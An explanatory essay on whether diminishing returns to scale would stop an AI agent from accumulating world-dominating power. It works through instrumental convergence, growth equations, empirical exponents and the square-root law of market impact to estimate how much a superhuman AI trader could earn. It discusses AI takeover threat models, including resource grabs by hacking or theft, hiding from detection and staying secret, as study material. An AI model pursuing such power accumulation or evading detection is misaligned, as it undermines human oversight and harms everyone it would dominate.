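# Do diminishing returns to scale limit how far an AI agent can accumulate power?

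## What is the argument for unchecked accumulation, and what would count as a limit?

In economics, returns to scale describe how output changes when a producer increases all its inputs together. A bakery that doubles its ovens, flour and staff has constant returns if it bakes twice as much bread, diminishing returns if it bakes less than that, and increasing returns if it bakes more. In some well-known arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, an agent (a system that pursues goals by acting in the world) uses its resources to gain more until no person, company or state can stop it. Whether an agent could do that depends partly on whether, and how much, its returns diminish as it grows.

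### From useful resources to domination

The argument starts with *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracted the tendency. His example, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot has a reason to acquire computing power to run its algorithms and money to pay for chess books and tutors, and nothing in its goal rules out breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. It also has a reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and others can't take them first.

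The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His thesis is that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, because those means raise the chance of success across many goals and situations. The means he lists include resources, self-preservation, better technology and greater intelligence.

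Joined to Bostrom's later work, these ideas yield an argument in four steps:

1. More resources help with almost any goal, so almost any capable agent has a reason to acquire them.
2. A more capable agent acquires more of them than its rivals do.
3. Each gain makes the next gain easier.
4. The process runs on until the agent has a decisive strategic advantage.

In 2014, Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other respects large enough to "achieve complete world domination". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an analysis by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses that definition and examines whether a country could reach such a position through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone.

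Philosophers have concentrated on the first step and on how much follows from it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the usefulness of power shows that agents would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis, especially for agents within reach of near-absolute power. The third step instead concerns what happens to an agent that does try to accumulate power, whatever its motives.

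### The third step is an assumption about returns

"Easier" can mean two things. On the weaker reading, a larger agent gains more in absolute terms: at a 10% return, an agent with $1 billion gains $100 million, while an agent with $10 billion gains $1 billion. This requires only constant returns, under which an agent that reinvests everything grows exponentially. On the stronger reading, a larger agent also gains more for each dollar it already holds, so its growth rate rises as it grows. Forethought considers this possible for whole economies. One of its two arguments that a leading country could outgrow the rest is that growth may become faster and faster after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most mental work).

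Economists use "returns to scale" to describe a producer at one moment. More loosely, the phrase can also describe how an agent grows over time. An agent has increasing returns if its growth rate rises as it gets bigger, constant returns if the rate stays the same, and diminishing returns if the rate falls.

There are reasonable grounds to expect the third step to hold, at least for a while. Omohundro points out that an efficiency improvement takes resources to make only once, but benefits the system for the rest of its life. An agent with ten times as many computers would get ten times the benefit from the same better algorithm, which is a textbook source of increasing returns. An agent might also use its gains to make itself more intelligent, and so become better at making further gains.

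However, an agent that doubles what it owns usually cannot double its surroundings. A trader with twice the capital faces the same market, and a manufacturer with twice the factories faces the same customers. Returns can then fall even though the agent itself works as well as before. The chess robot has a reason to want another dollar however many it has, but the third step depends on how hard that dollar is to get.

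Finance is one example. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote in The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* that one can imagine superhuman AI "outsmarting financial markets", the first item on a list that ended with weapons beyond human understanding. In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, reportedly posted that a superhuman AI would make money fastest in the financial markets, so the first laboratory to build one would keep quiet about it for as long as possible and would not bother to sell access. The evidence for his wording is second-hand and comes from Nikulina's paraphrase in *Financial markets offer fastest profits for superhuman AI, Ethan Mollick notes* and an AI-generated article, gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues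 First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026). The Independent article is a firmer source for the general idea, but it contains no claim about speed or secrecy.

Suppose such a laboratory began with $1 billion and earned 50% a year. It would have about $58 billion after ten years, $3.3 trillion after twenty and $192 trillion after thirty, which is more than the whole world now produces in a year. This assumes that the rate stays at 50% however large the fund grows. But a trader who beats the market does so at the expense of other traders, who have a limited amount of money to lose, so the rate has to fall at some point along that path. The argument depends on whether it falls before or after the laboratory has enough to dominate everyone else, and on how far it falls.

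### Average and marginal returns

Power here means the ability to bring about outcomes despite others' opposition. Money, computing power, organisations and armed force are means to it. An agent can therefore double its money without doubling its power, and a limit on how much money it can accumulate need not limit its power.

A friction is any cost that rises with an agent's size or speed of growth and so lowers the return on its next unit of resources. Suppose a trader has an edge of 10% a year, meaning an expected return 10 percentage points above the market's before trading costs. Suppose also that these costs grow with the square of the capital invested, because larger orders are more expensive to carry out. If the trader invests *K* million dollars, the yearly profit above the market's is 0.10*K* − 0.0005*K*² million dollars.

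| Capital | Gain before costs | Trading costs | Profit | Average return | Return on the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | $5m | $1.25m | $3.75m | 7.5% | 5% |
| $100m | $10m | $5m | $5m | 5% | 0% |
| $150m | $15m | $11.25m | $3.75m | 2.5% | −5% |
| $200m | $20m | $20m | $0 | 0% | −10% |

The average return is profit divided by capital. The marginal return, in the last column, is what one more dollar would add. At $100 million, the trader still beats the market by 5% on average, but an extra dollar would earn only the market's return. The strategy's capacity is therefore $100 million, the capital beyond which it earns no further profit above the market's. A trader who watched only the average would keep expanding because it still beat the market, and at $200 million would earn no profit above the market's.

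An agent that has filled one strategy can still grow by putting money elsewhere, though. Omohundro describes a "resource balance principle", by which a rational system shifts resources between uses until the last unit contributes equally in each. Suppose the trader had a second investment that paid a steady 3% above the market. It would put $70 million into the strategy, at which point the marginal return there drops to 3%, and everything else into the second investment. With $200 million it would earn about $8.5 million a year, compared with at most $5 million from the strategy alone. Each further dollar would earn 3% for as long as the second investment kept paying that rate. Evidence that one fund or trading strategy has filled up is therefore weaker evidence of a limit on an agent that can move into other lines of business. A limit on the agent as a whole would require frictions in all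 the uses open to it.

### Slowing down, stopping and falling behind

People who say diminishing returns will restrain a powerful AI may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The mildest claim is that returns fall as the agent grows. Even so, the agent could keep growing forever and eventually overtake everybody. A bolder claim is that the return on further resources reaches zero. Even then, the trader at capacity still makes $5 million a year on the capital already in use, but it can no longer compound its gains, so its wealth grows by a fixed sum each year instead of a fixed percentage.

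The claim that the agent loses ground relative to others bears most directly on domination, and it depends on how the agent's growth rate compares with everyone else's. If an agent holds 1% of the world's resources and everyone else's holdings grow by 3% a year, the agent will own half of everything in about 20 years if it grows by 30% a year, and in about 70 years if it grows by 10%. If it grows by 2%, it gets richer every year but its share shrinks. Falling returns are therefore not enough to show that an agent would lose ground, and an agent can lose ground while its returns are still well above zero. Even a large friction leaves relative positions unchanged if it slows every actor equally, but a friction that increases with an actor's size protects smaller actors against larger ones.

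Whether a strategic advantage is decisive depends on what others have. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to threaten destruction. Half of the world's resources would not necessarily be enough, since the owners of the other half might combine. A much smaller share might be enough if it included a weapon that nobody could counter. Forethought's analysis deliberately leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader from pulling ahead. This is a fair way to isolate the economics, but it excludes one of the likelier reasons for growth to stop.

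### Getting resources and having them

Diminishing returns can mean that resources become harder to get or that they become less useful to the agent that has them, and the two are easy to confuse. The first affects how much an agent can accumulate, and the second affects how much it would choose to. A person with a comfortable income may turn down overtime because more money would change little in their life, even though the overtime pays as well as ever.

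Bostrom argues against relying on modest goals to stop an AI from accumulating resources. His example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification, and then to check the checks. Each check is worth far less than the one before. But if acquiring more resources has no relevant downside for the agent, and no other action has a higher expected value, even a tiny benefit is a reason to continue.

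The argument depends heavily on the condition about cost. Bostrom defends it by noting that a civilisation able to build a self-reproducing space probe could settle much of the reachable universe with a single successful launch, so expansion might continue "even if it were subject to steeply declining returns". This passage describes what he calls a singleton, an agent that faces no significant rivals or opposition. He is much more guarded about other agents. Those without easy means of acquiring resources, or of converting them into something useful, may often find that acquiring more is not worthwhile, and the same may be true of agents that compete with others of similar power. If rivals have already secured the accessible resources, a latecomer may find nothing left to take.

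Bostrom gives a good reason to think a dominant AI would still want to grow, but his argument does not establish that an AI could become dominant in a world full of competitors while keeping its costs low. An AI trying to do so would face at least four frictions. Market impact is the price movement a trader causes against itself by buying or selling. Illiquidity is the difficulty of selling a large holding quickly without pushing its price down, so the holding may sell for much less than its value on paper. Coordination overhead is the effort an organisation spends on keeping its parts informed, consistent and working to the same end. Detection risk is the chance that others notice what an agent is doing and act to stop it. Haste tends to make all four worse, which weighs against the chess robot's reasons for acquiring resources as early as it can.

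## How much do diminishing returns slow growth?

Whether these frictions would keep an agent from outgrowing everyone else depends on how steeply its growth rate falls as it gets bigger. A short equation makes the question precise:

`dW/dt = c × W^a`

Here *W* is the agent's resources as a multiple of its starting amount, and the left-hand side is how fast they grow. The constant *c* is the initial growth rate, when *W* is 1. The exponent *a* sets the returns, in the looser sense of how growth changes with size. When the agent doubles in size, its yearly gain doubles if *a* is 1, but rises by only 87% if *a* is 0.9 and by 41% if *a* is 0.5. Dividing both sides by *W* gives the growth rate, `c × W^(a − 1)`, which falls with size whenever *a* is below 1.

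### From runaway growth to a hard cap

Suppose that *c* is 100% a year and that the agent reinvests its gains the moment they arrive.

| *a* | Growth rate at 100 times the start | Growth rate at a million times the start | Years to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.1% | about 2,000 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 6% | 74 |
| 0.9 | 63% | 25% | 30 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 14 |
| 1.1 | 158% | 398% | 7.5 |

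Growth is exponential when *a* = 1. Below 1, resources grow as a power of time, following `W = (1 + (1 − a)ct)^(1/(1 − a))`. The agent can still become a million times richer within a few decades if *a* is 0.9, but this takes about 2,000 years if *a* is 0.5. The laboratory that turned $1 billion into $192 trillion in thirty years at a constant 50% a year would have well under $100 billion after the same period if *a* were 0.5.

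None of these paths has a ceiling. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, studied the same equation for whole economies and objected that economists tend to treat anything slower than exponential growth as stagnation. They show that output eventually passes any given level, even when *a* is negative and each year's gain is smaller than the last. The case *a* = 0 is the trader at capacity, who gains a fixed sum every year.

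When *a* is above 1, growth speeds up with size, and the solution becomes infinite after a finite time, which is ten years if *a* is 1.1 and two years if it is 1.5. No real quantity does this, so the equation must fail before then. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and projected, tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that population growth peaked in 1968 and then fell by half.

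The trader whose costs grew with the square of capital faced a different kind of limit, a hard cap. If the trader kept reinvesting everything in the same strategy, growth would slow steadily and stop at $200 million, tracing an S-shaped curve. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that AI must follow such a curve because nothing grows exponentially forever, and a single binding constraint is enough to stop it. One commenter agreed about the shape but expected the curve to level off far above human ability. A distant cap has almost no effect until the agent gets near it. If *a* is 1 and the cap is ten million times the starting size, the agent still grows a millionfold in 14 years, less than six weeks later than it would without a cap.

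### When the agent's share stops rising

Forethought notes that if two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between them stays constant, whereas diminishing returns shrink it. Suppose two agents follow the equation above, and one starts with four times as much as the other. If the smaller one starts out growing at 100% a year, then after twenty years the larger has only 1.6 times as much when *a* is 0.9, and 1.2 times as much when *a* is 0.5. The gap in dollars still widens in both cases. When *a* is above 1, the ratio grows too.

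An agent that is much more capable than everyone else doesn't follow the same equation as they do, however. Suppose the rest of the world grows at a constant rate *g*. World output is a reasonable guide: it has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, according to Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projected 3.0% for 2026. The agent's share of the total rises for as long as its own growth rate is above *g*. It stops rising when the two rates are equal, which happens at

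`W* = (c/g)^(1/(1 − a))`

With *c* at 100% and *g* at 3%, the ratio *c*/*g* is about 33. If *a* is 0.5, the exponent in the formula is 2, and the share peaks when the agent is about 1,100 times its original size. If *a* is 0.9, the exponent is 10, and the share peaks when the agent is more than 10^15 times its original size. The table compares an agent that starts with $1 million to a world that starts with $400 trillion, which is roughly Forethought's estimate of the world's productive physical capital.

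| *a* | Size at which the share peaks | Years to get there | Largest share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.1 billion | 65 | 0.00004% |
| 0.8 | $41 trillion | 162 | 0.08% |
| 0.85 | $14,000 trillion | 216 | 5% |
| 0.9 | $1.7 billion trillion | 323 | over 99% |

At 0.5, the agent has about $10 billion after 200 years and is still getting richer, but its share of the world's wealth has already peaked and is falling. At 0.9, it owns as much as everyone else combined after about 83 years. Its share would peak only when its wealth reached about four million times the current value of all the physical capital on Earth, so the limit has no practical effect.

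All four of these agents have diminishing returns, yet one becomes a modestly successful business and another ends up with nearly everything. Most of that difference comes from the step from 0.8 to 0.9. We can therefore tell very little about whether an AI could come to dominate from the fact that its returns will diminish, unless we also know how fast they diminish.

Greater capability mainly raises *c*, because a better trader or engineer earns more from the same resources at any size. Doubling *c* halves the time the agent needs to reach any given size. It also raises the size at which the agent's share peaks, by a factor of 4 if *a* is 0.5 and by a factor of about 1,000 if *a* is 0.9. Greater capability therefore does little to overcome steeply diminishing returns, but a lot to overcome mild ones. For the $1 million agent's share to peak at $400 trillion when *a* is 0.5, its initial growth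 rate would have to be about 60,000% a year. A more capable agent might also find ways to raise *a* by weakening the frictions, and a small rise in *a* could help more than a large rise in *c*.

### Exponents from companies, coins and fortunes

Nobody has measured *a* for an AI agent trying to accumulate power. Researchers have estimated similar exponents for other things that grow, but these estimates only illustrate what values are possible.

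The closest evidence comes from companies. *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (Zhang, Kempes and colleagues, 2021) found that net income rises with assets to the power of about 0.85 in the United States and 0.83 in China, and used this to derive the growth of the average company. The model has no maximum size, but the average company outgrows the market only for a limited period, so its share of the market peaks. The paper also warns that small changes in the exponent have large effects. The estimate of 0.85 is in the range where the $1 million agent goes from negligible to dominant, so an error of 0.05 would matter a great deal. The estimate also comes mainly from company-years with positive income, which leaves out the losses that go with failure.

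Bitcoin's public transaction records give a similar number. In *Do the rich get richer?*, Kondor, Pósfai and colleagues (2013) compared the balance of every Bitcoin address at the start and end of each month. Among balances that rose, the average gain was proportional to the starting balance to the power of 0.857. A follow-up, *The rich still get richer* (2021), again found that 0.85 was the most plausible exponent for balances. This evidence is weaker than the agreement suggests, because a payment into an address isn't a profit, one person can hold many addresses, and Kondor and colleagues found that no single exponent fitted the whole range well.

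Personal fortunes, by contrast, seem to show increasing returns. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) used tax records for all of Norway from 2005 to 2015 and found that the annual return on net worth was about 18 percentage points higher for people at the 90th percentile of net worth than for people at the 10th. Debt costs explain the negative returns of people who owed more than they owned, but among everyone else the return still rose with wealth, fastest at the very top. Taken at face value, this means that *a* is above 1.

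High returns among the rich can also be read another way. Economists distinguish scale dependence, where being rich raises a person's returns, from type dependence, where people with persistently high returns become rich. *Rich Pickings* (Bach, Calvet and Sodini, 2020) uses the same distinction for Sweden. In the growth equation, scale dependence concerns *a* and type dependence concerns *c*. Fagereng and colleagues found evidence of both, with large and lasting differences in returns between individuals even after they allowed for wealth and risk. If the best investors had become the richest, a rich list would show high returns at the top even if every fortune on it had diminishing returns. The same caution applies to the World Inequality Report for 2026, which finds that the wealth of billionaires and centi-millionaires has grown by about 8% a year since the 1990s. That is well above 3%,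 so size has not stopped large fortunes as a group from gaining ground, but we can't infer the exponent of any one fortune from the group's growth.

For whole economies, the estimates lie on both sides of 1. Groth and colleagues fitted their equation to income per person in rich countries after the Second World War and got values equivalent to *a* = 0.83 for the United Kingdom and −0.43 for Germany. Germany's growth started at 12.4% a year, against 2.3% for the United Kingdom, and slowed much more sharply, which shows that a high *c* can go with a low *a*. They add that the data might equally reflect a transition towards steady exponential growth.

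Roodman gets the opposite result over a far longer period. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an essay that disputes whether growth has accelerated smoothly, he puts the exponent for world output since 10,000 BCE at the equivalent of about 1.55. His newer model, in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), gives 2047 as the median year for an explosion of output, although he grants that ordinary economic reasoning points to growth of 2.5% a year or less. Even if he is right about the world, individual actors in it may not have increasing returns. Zhang and colleagues observe that the stock market as a whole grows exponentially while the average company doesn't, probably because new companies keep replacing old ones.

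### Shocks, rivals and changing exponents

The equation describes smooth growth, but real growth is disrupted by shocks. When Roodman added random shocks to his model of world output and ran it repeatedly from the same starting point, growth took off by 3000 BCE in one run and still hadn't by 5000 CE in others. An agent could make a bad trade, have its assets seized or lose a data centre. How long the damage lasts depends on *a*. If a setback halves the agent's resources, then at *a* = 1 they stay permanently at half of what they would have been. With *a* below 1, the agent gradually catches up with its old path, and with *a* above 1, it keeps falling further behind. Diminishing returns therefore slow an agent's growth but also help it recover from any shock that doesn't wipe it out.

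The equation also treats *g* as fixed, but a large enough agent would change it. An agent that grew by selling useful services would make its customers richer, which would raise *g*. Forethought adds that those who are behind can copy the leader's technology without having to reinvent it, and can trade with one another. These effects would all make the agent's share peak sooner. An agent that grew at others' expense would lower *g* and delay the peak, but it would also give those others a reason to resist.

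The calculation also leaves out upkeep, such as replacing worn-out computers, paying staff and hiding stolen assets. If an agent spends a fixed fraction of its resources on upkeep every year, it eventually stops growing. The same formula gives its final size, with that fraction in place of *g*. For an agent that would otherwise start by growing 100% a year, upkeep of 20% sets a ceiling of 25 times the starting size if *a* is 0.5, and nearly ten million times if *a* is 0.9. Zhang and colleagues describe the same mechanism in mammals, which stop growing as adults because their energy supply increases more slowly with body size than the energy they need for maintenance.

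The most doubtful assumption is that *a* stays the same. For a trader, *a* falls as positions grow, because the cost per dollar traded rises roughly with the square root of the order's size. But *a* can also rise. In the model of *A Study of UK Household Wealth through Empirical Analysis* (2021), yearly gains have one part proportional to wealth and another that depends on a power of wealth. Growth is exponential at first and becomes faster than exponential once the second part dominates. Similarly, *a* would rise for an agent with several lines of business, each with its own exponent, because the one with the highest exponent, perhaps AI research, would come to account for most of the agent's gains as it grew.

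## Why does a large trader pay more?

A quoted share price holds only for a small number of shares. On most exchanges, traders who can wait post offers to buy or sell a set number of shares at a set price, and the exchange lists these offers in an order book. Suppose the cheapest sellers offer 1,000 shares at $10.00, another 1,000 at $10.01 and another 1,000 at $10.02. Someone who wants 100 shares pays $10.00 each. Someone who wants 3,000 immediately has to take all three offers and pays $10.01 on average, and the next buyer has to pay more than $10.02. This rise in price is called the large buyer's market impact.

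The offers on display are tiny compared with what large investors want to trade. *The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025) found that the offers at the best price typically amount to about 0.01% of a day's trading, even for the most liquid stocks in Tokyo. *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact* (Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2018) estimated that all the offers on display in a stock's order book amount to around 1% of a day's trading. Large traders therefore split an order into pieces and wait between them for new offers to arrive, though the price still moves. In the Tokyo data, an order for 0.01% of the day's volume took about 200 seconds and an order for 10% took about 90 minutes. Traders also left longer gaps between the pieces of larger orders, partly to avoid detection by market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day.

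### Prices that respond to information

The classic explanation comes from Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. His model has an insider who knows what a share will turn out to be worth, "noise traders" who buy and sell at random, and market makers who set the price. The market makers see only the total order, and can't tell how much of it came from the insider. But heavy buying is more likely when the insider has good news, so they raise the price in proportion:

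`p = p₀ + λ(x + u)`

Here *p₀* is the price before trading, *x* is the insider's order, *u* is the noise traders' combined order, and *λ* is how far each extra share moves the price. Because the market makers compete, they set *λ* so that they break even on average. *λ* is higher when the insider tends to know more, and lower when the noise traders trade more.

The insider takes this into account and stops buying before the price reaches the share's full value. If a share costs $10 and will be worth $20, the insider buys enough to raise the expected price to $15 and makes $5 on each share. One more share would still earn a profit, but buying it would raise the total cost of the others by more than that profit. In Kyle's version with repeated trading, the insider buys gradually and the price reaches $20 by the end.

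All of the insider's profit comes from the noise traders, whose orders hide the insider's own. If they trade twice as much, the insider's profit doubles. If the insider's news is twice as big as usual on one occasion, the insider makes four times as much from it. But if the news is always twice as big and the market makers know this, they double *λ*, and the average profit only doubles. An AI known for having better information than everyone else would therefore trade on worse terms than one that nobody suspected, which gives the laboratory in Mollick's post another reason to keep quiet.

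### The square-root law

In Kyle's model an order twice as large moves the price twice as far, so the total cost of trading grows with the square of the order. The trader with a capacity of $100 million at the start of this report faced costs of that kind. Measured costs rise more gently. On average, a large order moves the price by

`I = c × σ × (Q/V)^(1/2)`

*I* is the price movement as a fraction of the price, and *Q* is the size of the whole order, including all its pieces. *V* is the stock's daily trading volume, and *σ* is its daily volatility, the typical size of a day's price movement. The constant *c* is close to 1 and is unrelated to the growth rate *c* in the growth equation.

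For a stock with a volatility of 2% and *c* set at 0.84, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.17%, an order for 10% by 0.53%, and an order as large as the whole day's volume by 1.7%. If a trader divides an order into ten equal parts, the tenth part adds only 16% as much to the price as the first. The total cost still grows faster than the order, so an order twice as large costs 2.8 times as much to carry out.

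Trading more slowly reduces an order's price impact less than one might expect. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) compares two orders of the same size, one making up 0.1% of the market's trading while it runs and the other 1%. The slower order takes ten times as long, but both move the price by essentially the same amount.

The best evidence for the law comes from Tokyo. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. They treated a run of purchases or sales by one trader as a single large order and measured how far the price moved during the run. They analysed 2,299 stock datasets, separating the periods before and after the exchange updated its trading system.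 The average exponent was 0.489 and the average *c* was 0.84. When they simulated a market in which the exponent was exactly 0.5, they again measured 0.489, with almost as much variation between stocks, so the small shortfall from 0.5 probably comes from the estimation method.

Sato and Kanazawa also looked at the 1,293 most active traders individually. The average exponent was 0.493, and the variation was again about what chance would produce, so they found no sign of a type of trader to whom the square-root relationship doesn't apply. However, the average *c* was 1.5 across traders, compared with 0.84 across stocks. We know how costs change with size better than we know what an order of a given size will cost a given trader.

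A more recent study of Apple shares, Vasaikar's *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026), points the same way, but its evidence is much weaker. It used 178 days of Nasdaq data from December 2024 to August 2025. These data don't identify traders, so Vasaikar had to guess which trades belonged to the same order, and he based his main estimate on 1,012 reconstructed orders. He estimated *c* at 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for other people's trades that had probably been mixed in. He estimated the exponent at 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.66. This rules out Kyle's straight line for Apple shares but leaves the exact exponent uncertain.

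### Information or mechanics?

Researchers disagree about why the law holds. The main rival to Kyle's account starts from the fact that most people who would trade at some price don't display their offers. Few of them would sell just above the current price, because most who would accept that price have already sold. More would sell at higher prices. If the number of shares for sale at each price rises in proportion to that price's distance from the current one, a buyer must buy four times as many shares to push the price up twice as far. The price therefore rises with the square root of the order's size, even if nobody learns anything from the order.

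Maitrier and colleagues tested this by scrambling the labels that linked trades to traders in the Tokyo data. The artificial large orders this created had the same average impact as real ones. In *Generating realistic metaorders from public data*, Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025) randomly assigned public trades in European futures and French shares to imaginary traders and again found the square-root law. They conclude that the average short-term impact is mechanical and doesn't come from the market learning what traders know.

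The experiments are good evidence against theories in which market makers can identify informed traders and respond to them differently. They are weaker evidence against Kyle's model, in which market makers can't tell traders apart and would move the price just as far for a noise trader. The strongest evidence against his model is that measured price impact doesn't grow in proportion to order size.

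*Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) offers a third explanation. Other traders quickly exploit any predictable pattern in prices, so prices should be close to unpredictable both with and without a particular investor's trades. The investor's impact must then build up like a random walk, whose typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. In their October 2026 reply, Bouchaud and colleagues object that this gives the typical size of the impact but not its average in the direction of the order. They argue that the average would follow only if the market could work out which anonymous trades belong together, which they find implausible. Bonart's explanation would also imply that an isolated order, placed long after the investor's last one, shouldn't obey the square-root law. Data from their own firm, the investment manager Capital Fund Management,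 don't seem to support this, though they say they need to look again. They favour a mechanical explanation but grant that the question is still open, because the leading mechanical model predicts a clean square root only at much higher trading rates than those at which researchers observe it.

If price impact came mainly from information, a very capable trader could cut its costs by seeming uninformed. That would help much less if impact is mechanical, because the trader would still have to find enough people willing to take the other side, even if its order revealed nothing.

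### The best size for a trade

Suppose a trader expects a stock to rise by a fraction *e*, its edge, and can hold the shares until they do. The price follows the same square-root curve while the order is running, so the average price paid is higher than the starting price by two thirds of the final impact. Leaving aside the cost of selling again, the profit is

`eQ − (2/3) × cσ × Q × (Q/V)^(1/2)`

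Another dollar of stock adds *e* to the profit and `cσ(Q/V)^(1/2)` to the costs. The trader should therefore stop when the impact has grown as large as the edge, which happens at

`Q* = V × (e/cσ)^2`

At this size, trading costs take two thirds of the edge, leaving a profit of *eQ\**/3. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) finds the same two thirds in a fuller model in which impact fades over time. The table uses the same stock as before and assumes that $1 billion of it trades each day.

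| Edge | Best order | Share of daily volume | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $22m | 2% | $18,000 |
| 0.5% | $89m | 9% | $148,000 |
| 1% | $354m | 35% | $1.2m |
| 2% | $1.4bn | 142% | $9.4m |

Doubling a trader's edge quadruples the most profitable order size and multiplies the profit by eight, which favors very capable traders. A less capable trader can't make up for a small edge by trading more money. At an edge of 0.5%, for example, an order of $200 million would earn nothing.

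The factor of eight depends on several assumptions, and some of them are least likely to hold for the kind of trader in question. Bonart argues that impact grows more nearly in proportion to order size when a trader has a strong short-term edge relative to its impact. If impact were fully proportional, doubling the edge would only double the best order and quadruple the profit. In his theory, the change from one pattern to the other happens at about the point where impact matches the edge. The best order also lies there, so the true factor may be between four and eight.

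The market may also adapt. *Diffusive Market Impact* (2026) warns that traders estimate an impact law under one pattern of orders and then assume it will still hold when the pattern changes. A strategy that looks cheap under the old law may itself change the law. Underestimating costs is the more damaging mistake. Hey and colleagues found that traders who overestimate their costs trade too little and lose some profit, while those who underestimate the cost of large orders can turn a good forecast into a loss.

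The bottom half of the table also goes beyond the evidence. In about 8 million orders for US shares from 2007 to 2010, Bucci and colleagues found that price impact grew with the square root of order size for orders between roughly 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. Impact was closer to proportional below that range and hard to interpret above it. *Beyond the square root* (2014) found that a logarithm, which flattens out faster than a square root, fitted similar US data over a much wider range of sizes. If that held for very large orders, they would cost less than the formula implies. On the other hand, an order for more shares than the market normally trades in a day might cost more than the formula implies, or go unfilled, because other traders don't have to keep selling.

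If the trader must later sell the shares with the same price impact, the total cost of an order of any given size doubles, and the most profitable order size and the profit both fall to a quarter of the figures in the table.

### Could an AI make 2% a day?

*Potential bottlenecks to taking over the world* is a short story on the forum LessWrong in which an AI explains to its maker why conquering the world will take at least 15 years. The AI expects to make little from the stock market, partly because it starts with hardly any money. One commenter thought this far too pessimistic and suggested that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make 2% a day by anticipating other traders' moves. At that rate, $1 million would become about $2.8 trillion after three years of 250 trading days each.

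Another commenter answered that "the stock market has exhaustible gradients". If an AI predicts that a $10 share in a drug company will be worth $20 when trial results come out, it can buy only so many shares before its own purchases push the price to $20. The more money it has, the sooner this happens, which is why the returns of successful hedge funds (investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions) tend to fall as the funds grow.

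We can use the square-root law to estimate this roughly. If a stock's daily movements follow a bell curve with a volatility of 2%, it moves by about 1.6% on an average day. A day trader who always knew which way each stock would move, but not how far, would therefore gain about 1.6% on an average day before costs. Even before costs, it would need borrowed money to make 2% on its capital. Suppose the trader did this with every listed share in the world, worth $100 trillion in total. According to Bucci and colleagues, about 0.5% of the stock market's value changes hands each day, so daily trading would be $500 billion.

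The trader has to sell by the evening everything it bought in the morning, so it pays for impact twice. Its most profitable purchase is then about 23% of the day's volume, which earns it about $600 million. Starting from $1 million, the trader could compound at 2% a day for a little over two years, until it had about $30 billion. After that it would gain about $600 million a day however much it had, as in the growth equation when *a* is 0. It would finish the third year with about $170 billion, compared with $2.8 trillion if it could keep compounding. Knowing the size of each movement as well as its direction would raise the $170 billion to about $400 billion.

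These figures are crude because they extend the law well past the range in which anyone has measured it, and they leave out how everyone else would react to a trader involved in almost half of all transactions. They also exclude bonds, currencies and price changes within the day. But they show that there is a limit to what an agent could earn by trading, even with near-perfect foresight, and that the limit is high enough that an agent could stop compounding and still be one of the richest actors in the world.

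A third argument in the exchange is that an AI can find more trades by thinking more. An AI that doubled its computing capacity could repeat its search for underpriced shares, and it could look where nobody currently looks, for example by inferring the results of a clinical trial from data about the participants. The formula supports this up to a point. Two unrelated mispriced stocks yield twice the profit of one, because buying the first needn't make the second more expensive. An AI that found ten times as many opportunities of the same quality could invest ten times as much money, while a human firm might run out of analysts first. However, the calculation above already assumes that the trader profits from every stock every day. More thinking can bring an agent closer to that limit, but to exceed it the agent would need other markets or more people to trade with.

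A very capable AI might have fewer people to trade with. Another commenter predicted that such an AI would take so much money out of the market that people would become afraid to make anything but long-term trades. In Kyle's model, the insider would lose half of its profit if half of the noise trading disappeared.

### Positions too large to sell

A trader who has driven up a price can't count on selling at that price. Maitrier and colleagues found that an order's effect on the price fades quickly at first after the order ends, then slowly. Earlier research that followed prices for several days found that little of the effect may be permanent. The paper value of a large holding may therefore fall before the owner starts to sell, because the owner's purchases were holding the price up.

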